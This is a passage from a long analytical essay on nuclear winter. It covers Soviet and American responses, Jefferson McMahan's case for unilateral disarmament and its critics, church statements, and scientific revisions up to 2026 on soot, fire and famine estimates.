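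The Soviet public heard much less about nuclear winter than foreign audiences did. When scientists met in Leningrad in May 1984 to discuss the environmental effects of nuclear war, TASS covered the meeting at length in English, but the leading newspapers, *Pravda* and *Izvestiya*, didn't mention it. *Izvestiya* printed a long article on the danger that July, but coverage then declined. Goure found a possible reason in the July issue of a Soviet civil defence journal, which warned that too much talk of this kind might "morally disarm our people before the aggressor".

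This fits the comparison of beliefs, except that Soviet officials had to claim to share the fear in order to spread it abroad. If the Americans had believed them, Soviet threats would have lost force too. This did little to weaken those threats in practice, because American analysts could see that Soviet missiles had not changed and so gave the claim little weight.

The Soviet campaign shows that a government may consider its rival's fear of nuclear winter useful, but not that this fear would have given Moscow an advantage, because the American government never let nuclear winter change its strategy. There has been no crisis between two nuclear powers in which one openly feared nuclear winter and the other did not.

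### Gorbachev's recollection

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, later gave a conflicting account. He told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard in a 2000 interview for the online magazine Salon that nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us, to people of honor and morality", to act. Scouras and colleagues quote the remark but object that little evidence from the late Cold War connects nuclear winter with the dramatic cuts in Soviet arsenals.

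The intelligence assessment can't settle the matter, because it was finished three months before Gorbachev took office. Goure's account ends in mid-1986, more than a year before the superpowers signed their first treaty abolishing a whole class of nuclear missiles. If the influence Gorbachev described came later, neither source could have covered it.

Gorbachev's word alone is weak evidence that nuclear winter changed Soviet policy. He was speaking more than ten years after the events, and a retired statesman has reason to remember moral motives. He also had other motives, including the cost of the arms race. In April 1986 the explosion of the Chernobyl reactor gave the leadership direct experience of radioactive contamination, and Goure expected it to influence their view of nuclear war more than any computer model of the climate would. Gorbachev also claimed only that the theory was a "stimulus."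 He may well have found it persuasive, or useful in arguing for cuts that he already wanted. A record of a leadership meeting, a change in target lists or a decision to store more grain would be much stronger evidence. Without it, there is no good reason to think that nuclear winter altered Soviet forces or plans.

### Whether to admit the fear

If a government says it believes in nuclear winter, its rivals may think it less likely to retaliate and its allies may doubt its protection. If it hides the belief, it can't easily explain a change in its plans, so it leaves them as they are. Cities remain among the likely targets, nobody stores food, and voters can't judge a risk that their government has privately considered.

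The American government studied the danger. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, has released a February 1984 briefing in which the Defense Nuclear Agency warned of "atmospheric trauma" after a nuclear war. It has also highlighted a 1988 study in which several agencies projected "severe disruption" of the production, processing and distribution of food. Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible", but American strategy hardly changed.

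Some measures would reduce the harm from a nuclear winter without revealing much fear of it. Officials can defend lower yields and more accurate weapons on military grounds, and they can avoid striking cities because killing civilians is wrong. They can develop crops that tolerate cold and dim light, or store grain against volcanic eruptions and droughts as well as war. Large-scale preparations are harder to disguise. American analysts had planned to treat Soviet food stockpiles as evidence of fear, and Soviet analysts could have interpreted American stockpiles the same way. They might also have seen them as preparations for a war that the United States expected to survive.

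A government can also admit that it fears nuclear winter and limit how much this weakens its threats by keeping the option of a small reply, as Weinberger and Wohlstetter wanted. Scouras and colleagues think that diplomatic, economic and conventional military measures together might sometimes be punishment enough for the smallest kinds of nuclear attack. Because deterrence may fail, they recommend that the United States fund research to reduce the scientific uncertainties and look for a balance between milder consequences and effective deterrence. Their argument explains why officials have been slow to take such advice, but it does not show that silence is justified. The disadvantage of seeming afraid is uncertain and probably small when the aim is to deter direct attacks, while leaving war plans unchanged would make any large war deadlier for everyone.

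Two governments that both believed in the danger could escape the dilemma if each could convince the other that it did. Speeches won't achieve this, as the American reading of Soviet statements showed. Joint experiments on large fires might have gone further, since both sides would have had to accept the same measurements. Some Soviet scientists were interested, but according to the CIA, higher political authorities had apparently vetoed the experiments. The analysts thought Moscow was reluctant partly because the results might have shown a milder winter than Soviet officials had described.

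## The moral case for disarming alone after nuclear winter

A government that can't agree on cuts with its rival could still give up its own nuclear weapons. Before 1983 most writers on deterrence thought the risk too great, because the rival could then attack or blackmail a country that couldn't retaliate. The nuclear winter finding meant that nuclear war would be a greater evil than they had thought, which strengthens the case for taking that risk. Its effect on the risk itself is harder to work out, since a rival that fears for its own climate has less reason to launch a large attack but could still launch a small one.

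### Counting people who would never be born

Officials had thought of nuclear war as a loss of several hundred million lives at most, and some argued that killing everyone on Earth would be only about ten times worse. Sagan disagreed, because extinction would also prevent all later generations from living. He assumed a constant population, lifetimes of about 100 years, and a future of ten million years, roughly what a successful species can expect. With about 5 billion people alive at any time, that comes to 500 trillion future people. He concluded that a war that ended the species had stakes a million times greater than one that killed hundreds of millions.

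Taken literally, this makes a one-in-a-million chance of extinction as bad as the certain death of 500 million people. If disarming alone lowered the chance of extinction by that much, the benefit would outweigh almost any harm a conqueror could do. But if disarming raised the chance by the same amount, perhaps by tempting a reckless rival into a wider war, Sagan's arithmetic would count just as strongly against it. Nobody can estimate such small changes, so the number indicates how much extinction matters but not which policy makes it less likely.

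### McMahan's argument for disarmament

The philosopher Jefferson McMahan, in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), compared American deterrence with a policy of "nonnuclear defense". Under this policy the United States would scrap all its nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did, and rely on stronger conventional forces, a militia or civil defence. He wrote the essay in the spring of 1983, before he knew of nuclear winter, but said in a closing note that the finding strengthened his argument.

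1. Nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination (a) for future generations, (b) for people in the United States and its allies, and (c) for everybody else, including the Soviets.
2. It is therefore considerably more important to prevent nuclear war than to prevent Soviet domination.
3. Deterrence will probably prevent Soviet domination, but it carries a significant risk of nuclear war within, say, 30 years.
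4. Giving up nuclear weapons would make nuclear war less likely and domination more likely, but the risk of domination would not rise by much more than the risk of war fell.
5. The other bad effects of disarming would not cancel this advantage.
6. A policy is better if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a much less bad outcome more likely, as long as the rise is not significantly greater than the fall and other bad effects do not outweigh the gain.
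7. The United States would therefore do better to disarm alone than to continue with deterrence as it practised it.

McMahan defends 1b by arguing that a nuclear war between two armed sides would probably not stay limited, so most people in the United States and allied countries would die. Most people living under Soviet rule seemed to find life worth living. Anyone who would rather die than live under it could still choose death, but a nuclear war would leave people who wanted to live with no such choice. The survivors would probably not be free either, because any government formed afterwards would have to be authoritarian. Nuclear winter strengthens this premise, since hunger and cold would kill many people who survived the bombs.

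The finding has a mixed effect on premise 3. McMahan gives several reasons to expect war under deterrence: accurate missiles tempt each side to strike first, false alarms are common, the arms race produces new dangers, other countries copy the superpowers, and governments that threaten each other with annihilation learn to hate each other. If leaders believed that a first strike would ruin their own country, they would be less tempted to launch one. War under deterrence would then be less likely, and disarming would do less to prevent it. McMahan grants that his argument would be weaker if the risk of war were very low, but in his note on nuclear winter he mentions only the greater chance of extinction.

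Some invented numbers show how these effects oppose each other. Suppose that over 30 years deterrence carries a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war and a 2 per cent risk of domination, and that disarming cuts the risk of war to 2 per cent. The table shows how many times worse than domination a nuclear war must be for disarming to be the better choice. In the last column, fear of nuclear winter has halved the risk of war under deterrence to 5 per cent.

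| Risk of domination after disarming | War must be worse by a factor of | The same, if fear of nuclear winter halves the risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.25 | 3.3 |
| 42% | 5 | 13 |
| 82% | 10 | 27 |

In the first row, disarming lowers the risk of war by 8 points and raises the risk of domination by 10, so war must be at least 1.25 times as bad as domination to justify disarming. Someone who thinks nuclear war might end the human race will accept even the ratio in the last row, but those who expect a terrible war that most of humanity survives may not, particularly if the fear of nuclear winter is already helping to keep the peace.

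McMahan calls the size of the rise in premise 4 "a matter of speculation", and this is the weakest point of his argument. He relies on several obstacles to Soviet domination. Attempted blackmail would almost certainly make the United States rearm, and it would frighten other countries into building their own weapons. Even after a surrender, the Soviets would have to control a large and hostile country.

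Premise 5 has to account for conventional war, because a Soviet army might be more willing to invade Western Europe if nobody could respond with nuclear weapons. McMahan replies that an army strong enough to defeat an invasion is a more credible deterrent than a threat of retaliation. The combined economy of NATO's European members was substantially larger than the Warsaw Pact's, so he had no doubt that they and the United States could afford such an army.

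Kavka, whose paradoxes of deterrence appear in the first section, rejected the principle in premise 6. He proposed that when people can rank two disasters by severity and by likelihood but have no reliable numbers, they should choose the policy most likely to avoid both. In the first row of the table, the risk of one disaster or the other is 12 per cent under deterrence and 14 per cent under disarmament, so Kavka's rule favours deterrence.

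Kavka's rule depends on how probable the two disasters are and which is worse, but not on how much worse it is. Nuclear war was already the worse disaster, so nuclear winter changes the rule's result only if it changes the probabilities. Such a rule is hard to accept, because it leads to the same choice whether the worse disaster kills a tenth of humanity or all of it. Kavka conceded that limiting the disaster matters more than avoiding it when the risk of nuclear war is high. McMahan conceded that deterrence might be the rational choice if disarming made Soviet domination almost certain.

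### Whether it matters that future people exist

McMahan defends 1a in a separate section because his argument is long and controversial. Many philosophers deny that future generations can count in this way, on the grounds that nobody is worse off for never having existed. On this view, extinction harms only the people who die in it, while Soviet rule would harm both the people living under it and their descendants. Concern for future people then becomes a reason to risk nuclear war rather than accept Soviet rule.

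McMahan answers with an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Soviet domination would change whom people married and when they conceived, so different children would be born. After a few generations, nobody alive would have existed without the Soviet victory. If their lives were worth living, they could not complain that it had made them worse off. So neither the wish to spare future people Soviet rule nor the wish that there be future people can rest on the interests of particular people. From an impersonal standpoint, it is surely better for people to live worthwhile lives under a bad government, which would not last forever, than for nobody to exist.

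He then argues that there is a moral reason to bring happy people into existence. Almost everyone agrees that it would be wrong to create a person whose life would be worse than no life. The best explanation is that this would harm the person. But if creating a miserable life harms the person who lives it, creating a good life benefits the person who lives it, and we have some reason to benefit people.

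Many people accept a duty not to create miserable lives but feel no duty to create happy ones. McMahan considers the most plausible defence of that position, which he calls the Complainant Requirement. It says that an act is wrong only if it is bad for somebody who exists or will exist. A miserable child can complain of being created, but nobody exists to complain when a happy child is not conceived. McMahan objects with a case taken from Parfit, in which a policy slightly benefits the living and greatly lowers the quality of life centuries later, though life remains worth living. The policy also changes who is born, so nobody can complain of it. The requirement therefore permits the policy, yet the policy seems clearly wrong.

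This is a strong objection to the requirement, but it does not prove that we owe anything to people who may never exist. One can condemn the wasteful policy because there will be people in the future who could have been better off, and still think that nobody is wronged if there are no people in the future.

McMahan himself shows that the number of lives lost is only part of what makes extinction bad. Suppose humanity could settle a second planet and so double the number of future people. Failing to do so would prevent as many lives as extinction on Earth would, but hardly anyone thinks it would be nearly as bad. McMahan attributes the difference to what else extinction would end. People rely on their successors to finish what they have begun and to carry on their culture, and much of what they do would lose its meaning if they expected no successors.

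This weakens Sagan's calculation as a guide to policy. If extinction is bad partly because it ends a culture and takes meaning from present lives, its badness is not proportional to the number of unborn people. McMahan also suggests that below a certain quality of life, no increase in population can make up for a further decline in quality. He wants to avoid what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

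One can therefore reject the 500 trillion figure and still accept premise 1a, which requires only that losing humanity, or most of it, would be much worse for the future than a period of Soviet rule. Nuclear winter matters here because it made that loss more likely. When McMahan wrote the essay, most scientists thought extinction improbable, but by the time he added the note, he believed they had raised their estimates of its likelihood.

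### Countries outside the war

McMahan had to be cautious about 1c because the effects of a nuclear war on neutral countries were uncertain. If the war left them with some fallout, more cancer and a ruined economy, the comparison with Soviet rule was closer. He thought the upheaval would still bring repressive governments to power, and that for many people a Soviet-dominated world might be no worse than the one they had. He asked readers whether they would rather have been dissidents in Poland in the 1980s or in Iran under the Shah.

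If Sagan was right, neutral countries would suffer far more than this. He cited a Soviet simulation in which temperatures fell by 15 to more than 40 °C from Chad to Novosibirsk and from the Caspian Sea to Sri Lanka, with the worst cold in Afghanistan, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The modellers overstated how much light the dust absorbed, so these figures are too high. But even a much smaller drop would ruin harvests in countries that had no say in the war.

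Just-war doctrine, the Christian tradition on when and how a state may fight, forbids attacks aimed at civilians. It tolerates unintended civilian deaths only if they are in proportion to the good the attack does. In 1985 Weinberger defended American strategy on the ground that it didn't target population. That doesn't answer the charge of starving neutral countries such as India, because even if those deaths were a side effect, the doctrine would still require a military aim that could justify so many of them. A strike that kills thousands of people in the enemy's country and millions elsewhere is very hard to justify as a defence of freedom.

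Supporters of deterrence could answer that neutral countries gain from it too, if it prevents a war or a Soviet empire. Some neutrals might agree, but nobody had asked them. Sagan thought that they would now press the five nuclear powers harder to disarm, and that this pressure could be "at least marginally significant". He also claimed that exploding arsenals near or above the threshold would violate a 1977 treaty in which 48 states, including both superpowers, had renounced hostile changes to the environment. This is doubtful, because the treaty bans changing the environment as a means of destruction, and the smoke from a nuclear war would be a by-product.

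Nuclear winter would also harm nature, which is another bystander. The biologists Sagan quoted expected most tropical plants and animals to die out, along with most land vertebrates of the northern temperate regions. Even people who don't believe that nature has value in itself can count this as a reason against nuclear war. On a view that philosophers call weak anthropocentrism, nature matters because of people, who not only use it for food and timber but also learn from it and form their ideals in contact with it. Someone who holds this view can make human extinction the main concern and still count the ruin of the living world as a further wrong. It would also be a loss to any humans who survived.

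### Self-defence that destroys the defender

The usual justification for nuclear weapons was self-defence. A country, like a person, may use force within limits to stop an attacker. The American Catholic bishops' conference had already warned in May 1983 that even a defensive response to an unjust attack could cause destruction far beyond the limits of legitimate defence (USCCB 1983). The bishops were thinking of blast, fire and fallout. Nuclear winter adds the simpler objection that a large nuclear response would kill the people it was supposed to protect.

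One reply is that a soldier may rightly die for his country, so a whole nation might rightly risk death for its freedom. McMahan points out that a soldier accepts death in the belief that others will live on. If everybody dies, there is nobody left to defend. Even if each person is willing to risk his own life, it does not follow that they may together risk everyone's.

The objection from self-defence applies only to responses large enough to cause a climatic disaster. A country that answered one nuclear explosion on its territory with a strike on the missile base responsible would not destroy itself. So the objection rules out plans that depend on thousands of nuclear weapons, but it doesn't justify giving up every one.

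The finding also affects Kavka's defence of threats that it would be wrong to carry out. He required the threatened harm to be no greater, or not much greater, than the harm the threat prevents. If a massive attack would cause a nuclear winter anyway, retaliation might add little to it, and the threat could still pass the test. But a threat of massive retaliation against a small attack would fail by a wide margin.

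### Would a rival still attack?

A disarmed country can't fire back, so in the earlier calculation, *G* − *rR* − *qS*, the chance of nuclear retaliation (*r*) falls to zero. Only the expected harm to the rival from its own attack's smoke (*qS*) is left to deter it. If *S* is 50 and a large attack has an even chance of causing a nuclear winter, that expected harm is still 25.

Nuclear winter makes the worst threats less believable. A victor who used thousands of warheads to inflict the "complete chaos or extinction" Nitze warned of would share in the chaos. McMahan made a similar point about fallout before he knew of nuclear winter. He argued that to stop a disarmed America from rearming, the Soviets would have to destroy all its nuclear reactors, and that the vast global fallout would surely deter them.

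Nuclear winter makes threats of massive retaliation harder to believe, so a country that scraps thousands of warheads loses less protection than their number suggests. But it also loses the few warheads it could actually use, which matter most against a small attack.

The danger of nuclear winter deters only an attack large enough to cause one, and a rival has little reason to make such an attack on a disarmed country. McMahan thought it excessively cynical to suppose that the Soviets would destroy a harmless America out of malice. They would want something from it, and they could demand it with a few weapons. The Hiroshima bomb killed between 100,000 and 200,000 people, and Japan surrendered after a second bomb hit Nagasaki. Two warheads are far fewer than 500, the lower end of Sagan's range for the climatic threshold.

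Historians disagree about whether the atomic bombs shocked Japan into surrender. Ward Wilson, a critic of nuclear weapons, disputes the traditional story that they did, according to the review essay *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Weapons*, which finds his book clear but at risk of oversimplifying. Japan was already losing a long war, so its surrender doesn't prove that an undefeated country would give in. Still, the Americans could use both bombs without fear of retaliation, and a rival today could do the same to a disarmed country. Sagan accepted that an attacker might destroy 10 or 20 cities and remain well below the threshold for nuclear winter, and few governments would hold out that long.

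McMahan's definition of nuclear war slightly obscures this danger. He uses the term for extensive use of nuclear weapons and widespread destruction, so he counts one or two coercive strikes among the possible harms of Soviet domination instead. His usage is consistent, and he says openly that some of his premises would be false if such strikes counted as nuclear war. But disarming makes "nuclear war" less likely in his argument partly because his definition excludes the kind of nuclear attack that disarming makes more likely.

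### The shrinking list of targets

A country that gives up all its nuclear weapons offers its rival no reason for a disarming strike. Giving up most of them may leave it in a worse position, because an attacker needs two or three warheads for each target, so fewer remaining targets require a smaller strike.

| Targets left | Warheads needed | Compared with the threshold of 500 to 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
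| 1,000 | 2,000 to 3,000 | at the top or above it |
| 500 | 1,000 to 1,500 | in the middle |
| 250 | 500 to 750 | near the bottom |
| 100 | 200 to 300 | below it |

An attacker that must destroy 1,000 targets to disarm its rival risks ruining its own country, but one that must destroy only 100 can expect to suffer little from the smoke. With the invented values used earlier for a first strike (*G* = 10, *R* = 100, *S* = 50 and a 5 per cent chance of retaliation), the expected value of attacking rises from −20 when the chance of nuclear winter is 50 per cent to +5 when it is zero.

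The protection may disappear sooner than the table suggests. Sagan's threshold for high-yield explosions on the ground at silos was higher, at 2,000 to 3,000 warheads. An attack on 1,000 targets would barely reach it, and an attacker could disarm a country with 600 silos using no more than 1,800 warheads, fewer than the threshold. If a country cuts alone, its rival still has as many silos as before, so the country would need thousands of warheads to strike first and would no longer have them.

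Sagan saw this difficulty in the cuts he proposed for both superpowers. To address it, he proposed that each keep a retaliatory force that no attack could destroy, and reduce that force below the threshold later. Submarines at sea suit this role best because an attacker can't find them to target them.

The order of the cuts matters for a country that disarms alone. If it scraps its submarines and keeps 100 silos, it invites attack. If it scraps the silos and keeps the submarines, the rival needs very few warheads to hit the remaining bases and ports but gains little by doing so, because the submarines at sea can still retaliate. The country has then stopped relying on the climatic effects of an attack to deter its rival and gone back to relying on the threat of retaliation.

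Sagan thought a country might safely take modest steps alone, such as retiring some old weapons with very high yields. This would remove some of the warheads that raise the most dust while leaving other silos in place. He never proposed that the United States disarm while the Soviet Union stayed armed.

### The Methodist bishops

The United Methodist Church, which had about 10 million members, took a stronger position than the Catholic bishops, who had accepted deterrence on conditions. On 29 April 1986, after two years of preparation, about 100 Methodist bishops voted unanimously for the statement *In Defense of Creation*. They rejected any use of nuclear weapons and wrote that deterrence "must no longer receive the churches' blessing", not even as a temporary reason for keeping the weapons, according to Sojourners' *'Evangelists Of Shalom'* (1986).

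Nuclear winter shaped the statement's tone more than its reasoning. In the longer study published with the letter, the bishops wrote "under the darkening shadows of a threatening nuclear winter" (quoted in Political Theology's *On the 25th Anniversary*). *Bishops updating 'In Defense of Creation' document* (Green, 2007) describes the letter as a response to the possibility of nuclear war and the potential extinction of life. The conservative FrontPage Magazine later accused the bishops of endorsing Sagan's "spurious" theory.

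But the Methodist bishops based their case against deterrence on objections that would stand even if the smoke had no effect on the climate. They argued that deterrence had failed even as a temporary measure, because the arms race had continued and the superpowers used deterrence as an excuse for hostility. An earlier draft, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Methodist Bishops’ Nuclear Denunciation Goes Beyond Stand of Catholics*, applied the two just-war tests for conduct in war. The drafters wrote that any nuclear war was "bound to" violate the immunity of civilians horribly, and that nobody could wage one with the intention of doing more good than harm.

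The bishops condemned even the temporary possession of nuclear weapons, but they did not demand that the United States give them up at once. In the letter they asked for a multilateral freeze that each side could verify, as the Los Angeles Times' *Methodist Bishops’ Letter on Peace Will Be Read at Services on Sunday* reported. They also wanted a ban on nuclear tests, a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and no weapons in space. The main drafters admitted a conflict between the ideal and the factual here, but stressed that the bishops also called for unilateral and even risky steps, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Methodists Seek Freeze on A-Arms* (1986). Twelve of about 75 Methodist members of Congress had already objected that the bishops hadn't given enough thought to the Soviet threat.

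If possessing the weapons is wrong, a country should give them up without waiting for its rival to agree. If the country may keep them while it negotiates, then the bishops had accepted deterrence for a time, much as the Catholics had.

Paul Ramsey, an American theologian who had written on just war for decades, made the most detailed criticism of the statement in *Speak Up for Just War or Pacifism*. According to the publisher's summary, Ramsey (1988) found theological flaws in it that led to gaps in the moral argument and to "strangely utopian politics". He thought the bishops had avoided the choice in his title, between just war and pacifism. Ramsey had long rejected the pacifist reading of Christian love, and according to Providence (2019), he had earlier defended his view of just war against the Catholic pacifist James Douglass.

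The case for disarming alone depends heavily on whether one is a pacifist or a just-war thinker. A pacifist gives up nuclear weapons whatever the rival does, however much smoke a war would produce and however many targets it would hit. A just-war thinker has to judge each possible use by whom it would kill and what it would achieve. On this view, the deaths that nuclear winter would cause in neutral countries are enough to rule out every large attack, but that argument does not apply to a single low-yield warhead fired at a ship. The bishops rejected that use too, so they needed either an argument that even the smallest use would lead to a large war or a form of pacifism.

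Stanley Hauerwas, a pacifist Methodist theologian who wrote an epilogue to Ramsey's book, disliked the statement as much as Ramsey did. The Ethics and Public Policy Center's *The Hauerwas Theses* (1987) quotes his objections at length. He found it "odd and confusing" that the bishops claimed to go beyond both traditions without explaining what was wrong with either. He also thought they had made survival the highest good. Christians, he wrote, "must be ready to die rather than to act unjustly toward their neighbor", and should trust in a destiny that even the death of the human species could not destroy.

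Few people outside the church would take comfort from this, and McMahan's argument assumes that extinction would be among the worst things that could happen. But Hauerwas's principle doesn't support deterrence either, because a country that must die rather than act unjustly can't threaten to burn its enemy's cities to stay alive. He would have it disarm even if it expected to be conquered.

### From a minimal arsenal to none

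McMahan showed at most that unilateral disarmament was better than the deterrence of his day, with its thousands of accurate warheads. He thought a third policy might be better than either. Under what he called minimal deterrence, the United States would keep the smallest arsenal that could reliably deter a nuclear attack and use it only for that purpose. He thought this might be better than existing policy in some respects and worse in none, provided the remaining weapons could survive a first strike and allow a series of replies. It would certainly make a war less likely to end in extinction.

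He also regarded minimal deterrence as a test. If the Soviet Union responded to a large American cut with cuts, that would be evidence that it would not exploit complete American disarmament. If it became more aggressive, the United States would learn this while it still had weapons. The test is sensible but imperfect, since a rival may behave well towards a country with 200 warheads on submarines because those warheads deter it.

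Sagan also wrote that once the arsenals were below the threshold, governments could contemplate further reductions, and he warned that nations and global civilization would remain vulnerable even then. In their 1990 book *A Path Where No Man Thought*, he and Turco made minimum sufficiency the goal for the superpowers and considered abolition as a step beyond it.

Nuclear winter gives a country a strong reason to cut to a minimal arsenal but almost none to go further, because a few dozen warheads are unlikely to produce enough smoke to change the climate of the whole hemisphere. The last cuts are also the most dangerous to make alone, since a rival that keeps 20 warheads can threaten 20 cities in a country that has none. The case for abolition therefore has to rest on the direct harm those warheads would do to the people they hit.

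## How firm the finding is, from the 1986 reappraisal to 2026

The arguments so far have mostly used Sagan's figures from 1983. Scientists have since revised them, first towards milder cooling and then towards cooling that lasts longer. They still disagree about whether a city would burn fiercely enough in the first hours after an explosion to send its soot into the stratosphere.

### Milder cooling, then longer cooling

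In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published "Nuclear Winter Reappraised" in Foreign Affairs, which had published Sagan's case against a first strike. They reported that three-dimensional models gave milder cooling than the 1983 study, and they considered the most apocalyptic outcomes very unlikely. The winds in these models carry warmth from the sea, which the 1983 model had left out.

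The milder result, around 10 °C for the United States, still threatened a harvest that Sagan had expected to fail at 12 to 15 °C. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, a history of the dispute, similarly concludes that the large official studies of that decade softened the most extreme predictions of freezing but still found that a major superpower war would be a global catastrophe.

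Turco's team reviewed the evidence in Science in 1990 and held to its main conclusion that a nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter. It also listed open questions, including how much smoke the fires would emit and what the smoke would be like. Those two questions are still central to the dispute. Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*, know of no new climate modelling on the subject for about fifteen years afterwards.

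In 2007 Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and his co-authors returned to the finding with a model that reached 80 kilometres up, included a full ocean, and could simulate a decade instead of a few weeks. In the simulation, sunlight heated the soot and lifted it far above the top of the 1980s models. *Environmental consequences of nuclear war* (Toon, Robock and Turco, 2008) says the mass of soot takes about five years to fall to 1/e, or 37 per cent, of its starting value. Modellers in the 1980s had assumed about one year, which would leave less than 1 per cent after five years.

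The new work also covered a much smaller war, in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton bombs, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, over the other's cities. The team estimated that this would put about 5 teragrams (Tg), or 5 million tonnes, of soot into the upper atmosphere. The world would cool by more than 1 °C on average, to temperatures lower than any in recorded history.

| Soot | War that might produce it | Effects in the models |
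|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 small bombs on Indian and Pakistani cities | Cooling of more than 1 °C for years, and 40% less rain in the Asian monsoon region |
| 75 Tg | Less than half the soot from a war with 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons | Temperatures like those of the last Ice Age, and over 25% less rain and snow worldwide |
| 150 Tg | A full American–Russian war | Summer temperatures below freezing over much of the Northern Hemisphere |

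Several other groups have since found similar cooling from similar amounts of soot. They assume the soot is already high in the atmosphere, so their results support only the climate half of the calculation.

These results also weaken the idea of a threshold. Sagan expected little to happen below about 100 million tonnes of smoke, but 5 million tonnes of soot (the darkest part of smoke) already does serious harm in the newer models. Robock, Xia and Mian (2026), in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, say that the effects grow with the amount of soot. A planner who trusts these models can't set a number of burning cities below which the climate is safe.

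### From cold to famine

The first modern studies covered only temperature and rain. In 2020 Jonas Jägermeyr and colleagues ran several crop models and found that 5 Tg of soot would cut the world's production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans by about 12 per cent in the first year, much more than the worst natural variation on record. In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and others published a study in Nature Food that added fisheries and livestock and covered wars producing 5 to 150 Tg of soot.

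The Physics Today article by Robock and colleagues gives the results. Famine could threaten 1 to 2 billion people after one of the smaller wars, and about 6 billion would die after a war between the United States and Russia that produced 150 Tg. The calculation for the largest war assumes that:

- international trade stops;
- nobody wastes food, and people eat what is in storage within the first several months;
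- people eat half of all livestock in the first year, and then eat the crops that would have fed the other half;
- each country gives enough food for normal activity to as many people as it can, and everyone else starves.

The last assumption turns a shortage of calories into a number of deaths. This is a reasonable way to show the size of the shortage, but nobody knows how governments would ration food. Some countries might keep trading or find new things to eat, which would lower the toll. But the estimate also omits the loss of fertilizer, seeds, transport and workers, as well as fallout and the extra ultraviolet light from ozone damage. The researchers think they have probably underestimated the harm. Six billion is best read as the number of people the remaining food could not support under these rules, and it depends on the assumed 150 Tg of soot.

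### How much burns, and how high it rises

The committee that wrote the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) suggests estimating what a fire emits by multiplying four numbers:

E = A × F × C × s

*A* is the area that burns, *F* is the fuel per square metre, *C* is the share of that fuel that burns, and *s* is the soot produced per kilogram burned. A fifth number, the share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere, determines how much stays in the atmosphere for years.

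Toon and colleagues published their values for these numbers, so a reader can follow them for one 15-kiloton bomb exploding over a district with 20,000 people per square kilometre.

1. The fire burns 13 square kilometres, the area that burned in Hiroshima.
2. The district holds 11 tonnes of fuel per person, plus 8,000 tonnes per square kilometre that doesn't depend on population. That comes to 228 kilograms per square metre.
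3. All of the fuel burns, and about 2 per cent of it becomes soot.
4. Rain that the fire itself sets off washes out a fifth of the soot. The other 80 per cent reaches the upper atmosphere.

The result is about 47,000 tonnes of soot per bomb, or 4.7 Tg for a hundred bombs, which is close to the 5 Tg in the climate simulations.

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, challenged this estimate for the same hundred-bomb war. They simulated the spread of the fire and the rise of its smoke rather than assuming that a firestorm would form, and they used only about 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre. They pointed out that Indian and Pakistani cities are built of concrete, whereas Hiroshima was full of wood. In their simulation nearly all of the soot stayed low enough for the weather to remove it soon, and the war caused no nuclear winter.

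Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen published a formal comment in 2019, objecting mainly that the simulated fire had too little fuel to represent one in a dense city. Reisner's group replied with further simulations, including one with more than 700 kilograms of fuel per square metre. That one produced a firestorm, but the group argued that even this would not carry much soot into the stratosphere. This result deserves caution because the National Academies found that existing fire models can't yet capture how rubble, humidity and terrain affect a fire in a complex city.

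Surveys of real buildings suggest that both sides chose extreme values for fuel. American cities average 14 to 21 kilograms per square metre, streets and gardens included, and residential areas in the American South only about 8. The Los Alamos figure therefore fits a southern American suburb better than a crowded city centre. A survey of homes in Kanpur, in northern India, in the early 1990s found an average of 30 kilograms per square metre of floor. To reach 228 kilograms per square metre of ground, a district of such homes would need more than seven square metres of floor for every square metre of land, roads included. The survey counted only what was inside buildings, so vehicles and fuel stores would add something. Still, if total floor area is one to two times the land area, the likely figure is nearer 30 to 60 kilograms per square metre of ground.

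The other large disagreement is over how high the smoke would rise. The smoke of the Hamburg firestorm in 1943 rose an estimated 9 to 12 kilometres. The stratosphere begins at 7 or 8 kilometres near the poles but at 16 to 18 near the equator, so a plume like Hamburg's would have to rise further to enter it over southern Pakistan or India. Sunlight can lift smoke further by heating it. In early 2020, smoke from the Australian wildfires climbed this way from 14 to 30 kilometres in about two months.

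Those fires also provide the best measurement of how much smoke reaches the stratosphere. The National Academies put the share at 28 per cent, plus or minus 27 points. Some of the Australian fires never formed the tall storm clouds that carry smoke upwards, so the share might be larger for an intense city fire. It might be smaller for a fire in a suburb or among collapsed buildings.

The table applies these values to a hundred bombs and keeps the other assumptions of Toon and colleagues.

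| Fuel per square metre | Soot if 80% gets through | Soot if 28% gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 228 kg | 4.7 Tg | 1.7 Tg |
| 60 kg | 1.2 Tg | 0.4 Tg |
| 10 kg | 0.2 Tg | 0.07 Tg |

Fuel accounts for a factor of more than 20 and height for a factor of about 3. The two are linked because a fire with less fuel gives off less heat, so its smoke doesn't rise as high. The bottom row therefore probably overstates what a weak fire would deliver. Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at the Livermore weapons laboratory found this in 2020, when their simulated war cooled the climate much as Robock's had with heavy fuel but had no global effect with the Los Alamos fuel load.

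The smoke's composition also matters. Some simulations of nuclear war have treated the smoke as pure soot, which climbs fastest. The Australian smoke was only about 2.5 per cent soot, and the rest was paler organic matter. City fires burn more plastic and oil than forest fires do, so their smoke should be blacker, but nobody has measured by how much.

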